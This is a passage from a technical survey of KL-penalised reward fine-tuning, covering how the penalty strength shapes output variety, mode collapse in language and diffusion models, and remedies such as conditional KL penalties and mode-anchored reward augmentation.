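V_t is the same soft value that determines a language model's next-token probabilities, but computed for a noisy image instead of a partial response. For the standard normal reference and a reward of y, its gradient is t/((1 − t)² + t²), which is 0 at the start, 0.12 at t = 0.1 and 1 at the end. Uehara and colleagues warn against simply adding the gradient of the reward at every step, because it is only guaranteed to equal the gradient of V_t at the last step.

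Practical methods estimate the soft value from a few samples at each step, often only one. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this pushes too hard. With one sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the method follows the gradient of the average reward. For a reward that peaks at a, this is steeper than the gradient of the soft value, which allows for the fact that later steps will also favour the better outputs. With the standard normal reference and the memoryless schedule, their formulas give:

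| | Mean, as a fraction of a | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Target, k = β | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-sample guidance, k = β | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Target, k = 4β | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One-sample guidance, k = 4β | 1.28 | 0.02 |

In the last case, the outputs overshoot the best possible value and lose nearly all their variety, even though the reward has no errors. Adding samples helps slowly, because the distance between the outputs of one-sample and m-sample guidance grows no faster than √(ln m). A sampler whose output still depends on its starting noise errs in the opposite direction, which can hide part of the problem.

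For this example, dividing the strength of the guidance by 1 + (k/β)v_t corrects the error exactly, where v_t is the variance of the outputs that could still follow from the current state. Developers do not know this variance for real images, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune. They tried the correction on FLUX.1, an image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was how blue the image was, ordinary guidance turned a candlelit scene of a painter into a flat blue picture without the painter. The corrected guidance kept the painter and the warm light. Across their examples, it did at least as well as eight-sample guidance while using an eighth of the computation per step, though this judgment rests largely on comparing individual images.

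The correction does not help a model choose between distant groups of outputs. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce an output from either of two well-separated groups, and the reward is constant within each group but higher by R in the first. Under the target distribution, an output falls in the first group with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R/β)), or 95% when R = 3β. But the reward's gradient is zero within each group, so guidance with any finite number of samples produces outputs from the first group only half the time. Best-of-n raises this to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 94% for n = 4 and 99.9% for n = 10, regardless of β.

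### Physical energies

For molecules, the energy in the formula can be a physical energy. A molecule moves among many three-dimensional shapes, called conformers, and at a fixed temperature its arrangements of atoms follow the Boltzmann distribution. If U(y) is the potential energy of arrangement y, setting the reward to −U(y) and β to kT gives the correct factor, exp(−U(y)/kT), but the target distribution still multiplies it by the reference model's density, π_ref(y). To cancel that density and make the target the physical Boltzmann distribution, the reward must be −U(y) − kT ln π_ref(y).

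Havens, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint Sampling*, adapted adjoint matching to this problem. The method learns from the energy function, without example structures. As Shin and colleagues note, its paths all begin at one fixed point. The factor h₀ is therefore a single number, and there is no initial value function bias. Havens and colleagues used the method to generate conformers for many molecules, with a neural network as the energy function. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (2025) extended the approach to arbitrary starting distributions and tested it on molecular Boltzmann distributions. This extension lets the sampler begin closer to plausible structures.

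*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) applies one algorithm to both sampling and fine-tuning. The algorithm achieved state-of-the-art results in sampling systems of particles under the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard model of how atoms attract and repel each other. It also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with results competitive with existing methods.

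In the physical problem, the temperature sets β. At room temperature kT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, so a conformer with one kilocalorie per mole more energy than another is about 5.4 times rarer, if the two are otherwise alike. A sampler that gives any other ratio is wrong. When the reward is a predicted brightness or a preference score, there is no physical temperature to set β, so developers have to choose it by looking at the outputs.

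## How widely does the target distribution spread over possible outputs?

The choice of β affects how many different outputs the target distribution produces regularly. In the four-response example, the rarest response has a probability of about 18% at β = 1, while D has a probability of 99.96% at β = 0.1. Between these values, lowering β gives reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which can make the outputs more varied before it makes them less varied.

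### The odds between two outputs

Divide the target probability of one response, a, by that of another, b. The partition function Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(π*(a) / π*(b)) = ln(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

The log-odds between two outputs under the target distribution equal their log-odds under the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis of output variety on this formula.

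If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, their relative probability under the target distribution depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, even 0.1 more reward makes one response exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable as the other.

Two responses with the same reward, such as B and C, keep their reference odds at every β, because the second term is zero.

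When the response with the higher reward is the rarer one in the reference model, the two terms pull in opposite directions. They cancel at exactly one penalty strength:

β = (r(a) − r(b)) / (ln π_ref(b) − ln π_ref(a))

Above this value the target prefers the response that the reference model favours, and below it the one with the higher reward. The switch at β = 0.132 in GX-Chen and colleagues' problem with two good outcomes is a case of this. In the four-response example, B and D change places at β = 1/ln 6, or about 0.558. As β falls from a very high value, the ranking of the four responses changes five times:

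| β at the change | Responses that change places | Order below this β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | A and B | B, A, C, D |
| 0.91 | C and D | B, A, D, C |
| 0.87 | A and D | B, D, A, C |
| 0.83 | A and C | B, D, C, A |
| 0.56 | B and D | D, B, C, A |

D climbs from last place to first. B and C never change places, because their rewards are equal.

The reference probabilities in this example differ by a factor of ten at most, so several responses are reasonably common over a wide range of β. The reference probabilities of long texts differ far more. Suppose response A is exp(50) times as probable as response B in the reference model, but B has one more point of reward. B becomes more probable than A when β falls below 0.02, and their probabilities are within a factor of ten of each other only when β is between about 0.0191 and 0.0210.

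### From single outputs to groups

Odds of 10⁴³ to one between two responses do not by themselves show that the target distribution is narrow, because there may be a great many responses on the losing side. The formula also applies to groups. If every response in group G has one reward and every response in group H has another, the odds between the groups are

π*(G) / π*(H) = (π_ref(G) / π_ref(H)) × exp((r_G − r_H)/β)

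If the reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.6, the whole response has a reference probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If its reward is 0.1 higher than that of every other possible response, the target at β = 0.001 multiplies its odds by 2.7 × 10⁴³, but it still appears only about 10% of the time. The other responses make up the remaining 90% because together they have almost all the reference probability.

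How concentrated the target is depends on β and on how much probability the reference model gives to each level of reward. Real rewards usually vary over many levels. When β is small, the target favours the highest level that the reference model reaches with a probability not much below exp(−Δr/β), where Δr is the gain in reward from reaching that level. If thousands of differently worded responses share that level, the target can produce many different texts even though their rewards are nearly the same.

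### When the rewards come from people's choices

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a fraction p of people prefer a to b, the difference in their rewards is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the formula gives

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, draw attention to the exponent. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the odds of a majority preference to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If the reference model treats the two responses alike, the target gives the majority's choice these probabilities:

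| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1, the target distribution matches the split in people's preferences. As β falls below 1, it puts more probability on the most preferred output.

This can affect problem-solving too. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred attempts use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, although only coordinates will work. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, only about 1.7% of attempts drawn from the target distribution would use coordinates. The chance that at least one of ten attempts uses them would then be 16%, compared with 99% if the model kept the original 60/40 split.

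They also argue that the optimum would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if people hardly care which. Whether it does depends on β and on how strong the preference is. If people are exactly indifferent, the rewards are equal and the odds between the two words stay the same as in the reference model. A 51% preference for one word leaves plenty of variety at β = 0.1 but very little at β = 0.01.

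*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the other factor, the reference odds. Suppose that 80% of people prefer a to b, but the reference model produces b 99 times as often as a. At β = 1, the target chooses a over b only 4% of the time, even though the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the reference model is so lopsided that the target almost never produces the output one side prefers. They point out that switching to another f-divergence does not remove the problem, since the reference probability still multiplies whatever function of the reward replaces the exponential.

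It seems normal for two responses to the same prompt to have very different probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B, one usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability under the reference model. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because each added token lowers a response's probability.

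Both effects can occur in the same pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer output a to output b, but the reference model favours b by 99 to 1. The target favours b at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it gives a 99.99% of the probability. It matches the 80/20 split only at β ≈ 0.23. Another pair would need a different value, and if the reference model already favours the majority's choice by 99 to 1, no value works. So no single β can make the target proportional to people's preferences in general.

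### How the spread changes with β

To follow the whole distribution, it helps to write λ for 1/β. (Earlier, λ stood for a Lagrange multiplier.) The target is then

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

The derivative of ln Z(λ) is the target's expected reward, E[r]. The log-probability of each response therefore changes at the rate

d ln π_λ(y) / dλ = r(y) − E[r]

A response gains probability as long as its reward is above the current average. Because the average keeps rising, a response with a middling reward can gain probability at first and lose it later. B, with a reward of 1, grows more common until the average reaches 1 at β ≈ 0.87, and declines after that.

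Weighting these rates by the rewards gives the speed at which the average rises:

dE[r] / dλ = Σ π_λ(y) r(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = Var(r)

As λ increases, the target's expected reward changes at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current target. This variance is never negative, so weakening the penalty by raising λ never lowers the expected reward, and the gains stop once all the probable responses score the same. Physicists use the same relation to connect a system's heat capacity to the fluctuations in its energy. A similar calculation shows that the KL divergence from the reference model grows with λ at the rate λ Var(r).

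The entropy needs one more step. Substituting the formula for ln π_λ into the definition of entropy gives

H = ln Z(λ) − λ E[r] − E[ln π_ref]

When λ changes, the average of any fixed quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. The derivative of the first term cancels part of the derivative of the second, which leaves

dH / dλ = −λ Var(r) − Cov(r, ln π_ref)

The first term is never positive and is zero at the reference model, where λ = 0. The covariance term can have either sign. It is negative when high rewards tend to go to responses that the reference model rarely produces, and subtracting it then raises the entropy. The two terms sum to −Cov(r, ln π_λ), so the distribution widens as long as higher-reward responses tend to be rarer under the current target.

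In the example, the covariance under the reference model is −0.317, because A is the most common response and has the lowest reward. The entropy therefore begins by rising at 0.317 nats per unit of λ. It peaks at β ≈ 0.87, where A and D have the same probability, and then falls:

| β | Expected reward | Variance of reward | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 2.7 |
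| 2 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 1.27 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 3.6 |
| 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.34 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.38 | 1.23 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses this probability to measure variety. Its reciprocal is the number of equally likely responses that would give the same collision probability.

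At β = 0.5, the target is further from the reference model than at β = 1, but still more varied than the reference model. Distance from the reference model therefore doesn't reliably show how much variety has been lost. If the rewards in the example were reversed, with 2 for A, 1 for B and C, and 0 for D, the covariance would be positive and the entropy would fall from the start, reaching 0.77 nats at β = 1. If the reference model were uniform, the covariance would always be zero, so the entropy could only fall as β decreased, as it does when a physical system cools.

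The sign of the covariance for human preferences is an empirical question. Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favour responses that base models found more probable, even among responses matched for correctness. A reward that reflected this preference would make the covariance more positive and narrow the target sooner.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of two distributions differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. By the gap identity, a policy whose objective is s below the maximum therefore has a collision probability within √(s/β) of the target's. For the reference model at β = 1, the bound is 0.43 and the actual difference is 0.09. The bound weakens as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, a shortfall of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which any two distributions satisfy.

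### Right and wrong answers as two energy levels

With a verifiable reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target distribution resembles the two-state atom, except that each energy level contains many states. Correct answers form the lower level and wrong answers the upper one. The reference model's probabilities of being right and wrong replace the numbers of states in the two levels.

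Let a₀ be the reference model's accuracy and a the policy's. The KL penalty splits into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = [a ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − a₀))] + a KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1 − a) KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

Here π⁺ is the policy's distribution restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to one, and π⁻ is the same for wrong responses. The part in square brackets depends only on the two accuracies. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the corresponding split for the forward divergence, where the weights come from the reference model's accuracy.

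The reward depends only on a. Changing the proportions among correct responses, or among wrong ones, adds to the penalty and earns nothing, so the best policy leaves both sets of proportions exactly as they were. This argument works for the forward penalty too. What remains is to choose a single number, the accuracy that maximises a minus β times the part in square brackets. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β):

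a = a₀ exp(1/β) / (1 − a₀ + a₀ exp(1/β))

| Reference accuracy | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 | β at which the target reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0.22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 0.07 |

Each value of β thus sets a threshold near exp(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Samples from the target are nearly always correct on problems where the reference accuracy is well above this threshold, and nearly always wrong where it is well below. As λ = 1/β increases, the target's accuracy a rises at the rate a(1 − a), so it changes fastest at 50%. This rate is the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1.

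The entropy divides in the same way. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the reference model's entropies among correct and among wrong responses, then

H(π*) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + a H⁺ + (1 − a) H⁻

Only a changes with β. As the target approaches perfect accuracy, its entropy approaches H⁺, which may be well above zero. Suppose again that B, C and D are correct and A is wrong. The entropy is 1.14 nats under the reference model, 1.24 at β = 1 and 0.90 at β = 0.1, and it never falls below 0.898, however small β becomes. With the original graded rewards, the entropy fell almost to zero.

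A fall in total entropy can therefore be harmless. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time, with 40 nats of entropy among its correct solutions and 60 among its wrong ones. A nearly perfect target has about 15 nats less entropy than the reference model, but all of the loss comes from moving probability away from wrong answers, and the correct solutions are as varied as before.

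In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a single idealised training step that maximises reward while staying close to the current policy. When rewards are either 0 or 1, this step leaves the relative probabilities of correct responses unchanged, although random noise in real training steps makes them drift.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out the force that the KL penalty exerts on two responses that the checker accepts, and finds that it opposes any departure from their reference ratio. The penalty therefore protects the variety that the reference model already has, but it also resists attempts to create more. If 99% of the reference model's correct solutions use one method and 1% use another, the target's correct solutions split the same way at every β. Because a checker can accept a flawed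 solution, the penalty may also preserve the ratio between a sound answer and a flawed one.

### Does the penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula. Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty prevents distribution collapse, so fine-tuned models keep the fluency and diversity of the original. GX-Chen and colleagues, in the title of their paper, describe the penalised objective as designed to produce mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones.

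*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives a formal version of the optimistic claim. It trains one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. The paper proves that if the reference model gives every output nonzero probability, so does the optimum. It concludes that the first model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution, where the support is the set of outputs with nonzero probability.

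The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish how large those probabilities are. At β = 0.1, the target in the four-response example gives A a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. A is still in the support, but a user would have to draw about 50 million responses to expect to see it once. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest rewards as the penalty weakens. Their own settings already concentrate it strongly, since their KL penalty of 0.01 and entropy bonus of 0.01 together give an effective temperature of 0.02. The first model earns 1 for an error that escapes detection and 0 for one that is caught, so an error certain to escape gets exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, times the weight of one certain to be caught, before accounting for the reference probabilities.

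The pessimistic claim is about where most of the probability lies. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal if all high-reward outputs have high probability, and they show that common settings produce targets that don't meet this definition. The target with 99.96% of its probability on D has full support but is collapsed in this sense, so the two claims are compatible.

A simple bound shows when full support is worth something. If all rewards lie within a range R, then Z lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/β), and no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β):

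π_ref(y) exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y) ≤ π_ref(y) exp(R/β)

When β equals R, the factor is only 2.7, and the penalty preserves the reference distribution fairly well. The factor is about 22,000 when β is a tenth of R, and about 10⁴³ when β is a hundredth of R. The penalty can usefully prevent collapse only if β is not too small compared with the differences in reward.

The disagreement is also partly about what to compare the target with. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve the original model's distribution, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want good answers to be about equally common. If B, C and D are correct and β is very small, the target gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which preserves their proportions under the reference model, but an even spread would give each a third. The abstract of the conference version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper lists equal verifiable rewards among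 the settings that tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region. By the ratio formula, this happens only if the reference model already heavily favours one region among the correct answers. The objective then preserves an existing concentration, whereas unequal rewards and a small β can create a new one.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that methods that minimise the reverse KL divergence are prone to mode collapse even when they aim at a Boltzmann target. This can happen when the policy is too inflexible to match its target, as in the bell-curve simulation, or when training stops before reaching the optimum. But minimising a different divergence would not spread out π* when it already has nearly all its probability on D.

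Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for collapse. With graded rewards, removing the penalty makes collapse complete, so their claim is hard to accept literally. Their more precise point is that one coefficient, β, controls both parts of the penalty, the entropy bonus and the pull towards outputs that are probable under the reference model. A developer who raises β to get more variety also increases the reference model's influence. In the example, raising β from 0.87 to 2 strengthens the entropy bonus, but entropy falls from 1.34 to 1.27 nats because the pull towards A also grows.

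## Why do fine-tuned models lose variety, and how much is due to the objective?

The reward mainly determines how much of the lost variety comes from the objective. If rewards are unequal and β is small, the target distribution is narrow, so even perfect training would produce a repetitive model. If all correct answers receive the same reward, the target keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, so any loss of variety among them must have another cause.

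### Measurements of variety

In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues used several measures of wording and meaning to test how much a model's outputs varied after fine-tuning on human feedback with PPO, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts. According to Skobelev and colleagues, who review this work, PPO reduced both kinds of variety in summaries but had no meaningful effect on variety in instruction following. In 2026 Karouzos and colleagues found that the largest drop in variety came during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others. The KL-penalised objective cannot explain a drop in the supervised stage, because that stage doesn't use it.

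Whether a model appears to lose variety also depends on how variety is measured. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on real chat prompts, a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while a score for variety of wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people, whereas these studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself. They asked four instruction-tuned models to answer three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups, and calculated how often two independent answers to the same question would match. For three of the models, the typical match rate was between 1.6 and 2.9 times that of two real respondents from the same group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human rate on all three surveys.

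Research on reasoning models often measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with verifiable rewards do better than their base models when k is small, but that the base models overtake them when k is large. The same year, Ganqu Cui and colleagues found a regular relationship between entropy and accuracy during this kind of training, with entropy falling as accuracy rises.

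### What entropy and pass@k reveal

Accuracy can rise as total entropy falls without any loss of variety among correct answers, because total entropy falls when probability moves from wrong answers to less varied correct ones. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Huang and colleagues found that wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. They suggest that this partly explains the roughly linear relationship between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues observed.

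A fall in pass@k is harder to attribute to the objective. If a model solves a problem with probability a, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − a)^k, which for a given k depends only on a and increases with it. With a verifiable reward, the target distribution is at least as accurate as the reference model on every problem, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. If a trained model does worse than its base model at large k, it must therefore have become less accurate on some problems, which would not happen at the exact optimum.

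Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, but average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%. The objective penalises the change on the second problem through both the lost reward and the divergence from the reference model. Performance on that problem probably fell because the two problems share the network's parameters, or because training rarely sampled a correct answer to the second. This argument applies only to problems used in training, because the objective guarantees nothing about unseen ones.

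### Dividing the loss between objective and training

Skobelev and colleagues give an identity that separates the two sources. Let C(π) be the collision probability of π, p the distribution that we would like the model to have, and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. Adding and subtracting C(π*) gives

E[C(π̂)] − C(p) = (E[C(π̂)] − C(π*)) + (C(π*) − C(p))

where the average is over repeated training runs. The first bracket is the part due to training, and the second is the part due to the objective. In the four-response example, with the reference model as p, three outcomes look like this:

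| Penalty and trained policy | Due to training | Due to objective | Total change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, policy reaches the target | 0 | −0.087 | −0.087 |
| β = 1, policy always answers B | 0.722 | −0.087 | 0.635 |
| β = 0.1, policy reaches the target | 0 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The last two policies are equally repetitive, but for different reasons. Better optimisation would restore the variety in the second row but not in the third, where the developers would have to change the reward or β. Telling these cases apart requires C(π*) as well as measurements of variety before and after training. C(π*) is hard to estimate for long texts because it requires samples from the target. Skobelev and colleagues present the identity as bookkeeping, and their experiments do not measure the two parts for reward fine-tuning.

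Two causes of lost variety come from the objective. A small β concentrates the target distribution when rewards are unequal, and a reward that favours typical text concentrates it further. Two other causes, incomplete optimisation and finite data, come from training, although errors in a reward model learned from too few comparisons also change the target.

The answer also depends on p. If the goal were an even split among the four responses rather than the reference model's distribution, the objective at β = 1 would account for a small loss of variety (0.028) instead of a gain.

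### When the reward favours typical text

People may prefer text that sounds familiar. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of a genuine quality score r₀ and a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

r(y) = r₀(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref(y)^(α/β), which combines with the π_ref(y) already in the formula:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r₀(y)/β)

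The target is now a sharpened version of the reference model, reweighted by quality. The bonus also breaks ties. Suppose that B, C and D have the same quality, A is worse, and α = 0.1. The shares of the three good answers are then:

| | Power on π_ref | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, any β | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 1.1 | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| β = 0.1 | 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| β = 0.01 | 11 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.0000003% |

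With the bonus, weakening the KL penalty pushes the model further towards the most conventional good answer. Two long texts can differ by 50 nats in reference log-probability, so even α = 0.01 could give the more typical one half a point more reward.

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues reported evidence for such a bonus in their 2025 work on a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. They found that annotators prefer text to which base models assign high probability. The responses were matched for correctness, but typical text may still be better in other ways, such as being easier to read, so part of this preference may reflect quality. The effect on the target is the same either way, and collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would only estimate the preference more accurately.

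Verbalized Sampling prompts the model to write several possible responses with their probabilities, instead of just one response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a training method for variety, describes such prompting methods as a partial remedy. Their partial success suggests that fine-tuned models can still produce many answers they no longer give to a plain request.

### Finite data

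A model fitted to a limited sample tends to be less varied than the source of the sample, even when its errors average out to zero. If a policy copies the observed frequencies of ten responses drawn from the β = 1 target, each response gets the right probability on average over many repetitions. But the policy's average collision probability is 0.350, compared with 0.278 for the target, because each sample over-represents some responses by chance and squaring gives extra weight to the common ones.

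Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected excess in collisions is the sum of three terms: the variance of the fitted probabilities, the square of their average error, and a term that measures whether the errors fall on responses that are already common. Only the third can be negative, so a model fitted to little data may also be too varied. They trained 20,000 small transformers on two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random parameters were too varied when trained on the least data, but not varied enough when trained on most of the larger samples.

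They then fine-tuned the four instruction-tuned models on real survey answers. With only a little data, the best-calibrated model, Qwen3.5-2B, got worse. On one survey, its typical match rate rose from 0.99 to 2.22 times the human rate before recovering. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four models' match rates were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys, and their answer distributions had moved much closer to people's.

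The surveys show that ordinary supervised training can remove narrow output when examples of the desired distribution are available, so the narrowness is not an inherent limit of these models. This does not establish that a shortage of data caused the original narrowness, because developers had trained the models on other data and for other purposes.

### A model that earns the same reward for 1 or 2

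GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Most runs reached nearly the full reward. But across several random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

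The target distribution has the same odds between 1 and 2 as the reference model for every β. If the reference model strongly preferred 1, a run that nearly always answered 1 might be close to its target, but that cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. All the runs started from the same model and had the same target odds, so training must have caused them to settle on different answers.

The penalty opposes this drift only weakly. Suppose 70% of the reference model's valid answers are 1. A policy that always answers 1 then scores only 0.36β below the best policy that always gives a valid answer. That is 0.011 at β = 0.03 and 0.0004 at β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. The objective has a unique optimum, but its value changes little as probability shifts between the two valid answers.

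Even small errors in the updates can therefore change the policy a lot. One source of error is the plain gradient, which raises the probability of common answers faster than that of rare ones with the same reward. Another is the randomness of sampling. Huang and colleagues analyse a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with no preference for any of them. Its parameters do not change on average, but its expected entropy falls with each update if the curvature of the entropy meets a certain condition.

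Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and in every round it draws eight samples and adopts their observed frequencies. The chance that two answers drawn from the policy differ shrinks by an eighth per round on average, from 50% to 13% after ten rounds. If an answer is missing from a round's sample, its probability becomes zero and it never returns. If the policy instead moves only a tenth of the way towards the observed frequencies in each round, the chance that two answers differ takes about 550 rounds to halve, but nothing reverses the decline.

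Huang and colleagues also tried giving every response a reward of −1, which makes the model avoid whatever it has just sampled. Entropy still fell over the long run, as the theory predicts for noise that averages to zero. In reinforcement learning on real tasks, methods that reduce noise in the updates, such as subtracting the group's average reward, preserved more entropy at a similar final training reward. These results support the idea that noise is one cause of collapse, but they don't show how much of the collapse it causes.

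### Holding the correct answers in place

The ordinary penalty has to do two jobs with one coefficient. A small β allows high accuracy, but it also leaves the odds among correct answers almost unprotected. Huang and colleagues separate the jobs with a conditional KL penalty, which compares the policy and the reference model only on correct responses:

E_π[r] − β KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺)

As before, the superscript + restricts a distribution to correct responses. This penalty is zero when the correct responses have the same relative proportions as in the reference model, whatever the accuracy. For every positive β, the optimum is therefore the reference model conditioned on the response being correct. Developers can raise β to penalize changes in these proportions more strongly without lowering the accuracy of the optimum.

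In practice, the method computes the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) for each correct response in a group and penalises only how far each log-ratio is from the average of these log-ratios. A general rise in the probability of correct responses shifts all the log-ratios together, so it is not penalised. The penalty does not apply to wrong responses, and it provides no signal when a group has fewer than two correct ones.

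The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset for up to 20 epochs. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved the variety of correct solutions about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. It also gave better pass@k than the ordinary penalty on three mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with no penalty were more accurate on problems like those in the training set, but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems.

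Like the ordinary penalty, the conditional one also preserves any imbalance among the reference model's correct solutions.

### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the proportions deliberately. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good response and picks an anchor z, the good response in the batch that the reference model finds most probable. It then replaces the reward with

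r̄(y) = r(y) if r(y) < τ

r̄(y) = r(z) + β (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)) if r(y) ≥ τ

A good response that is rare under the reference model gets a bonus that exactly offsets its low probability. Substituting r̄ into the target formula gives every good response the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). If B, C and D are correct and β = 1, each has a target probability of 0.277 and A has 0.170.

In the 1-or-2 test, many MARA runs produced both numbers almost equally often and matched ordinary training in correctness. The new target may not be the only reason for the added variety. When every answer in a group is correct, ordinary training gives them all the same reward, so subtracting the group's average leaves no reward signal. MARA's rewards still differ in that case, so training continues to favour the rarer answer.

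For the chat experiment, the researchers used a second reward model to score the trained Qwen3-1.7B models on separate prompts. RLOO is related to GRPO. The two MARA rows show results with reverse and forward KL penalties.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
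| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the best test rewards and the most varied wording, but it recovered none of the lost variety in meaning. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version clearly differs from the others on that measure.

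The molecule experiments compare REINVENT, an established method for training models that propose drug candidates, with and without MARA. In both tasks, the reward combines predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis. Yield is the number of different molecules above a reward threshold, and search cost is the number of reward evaluations needed to find 100 such molecules. The last column counts groups of structurally distant molecules. Each cell gives the result for REINVENT alone, followed by the result with MARA added.

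| Task and threshold | Yield | Search cost | Distant groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 / 6,834 | 1,042 / 1,015 | 67 / 59 |
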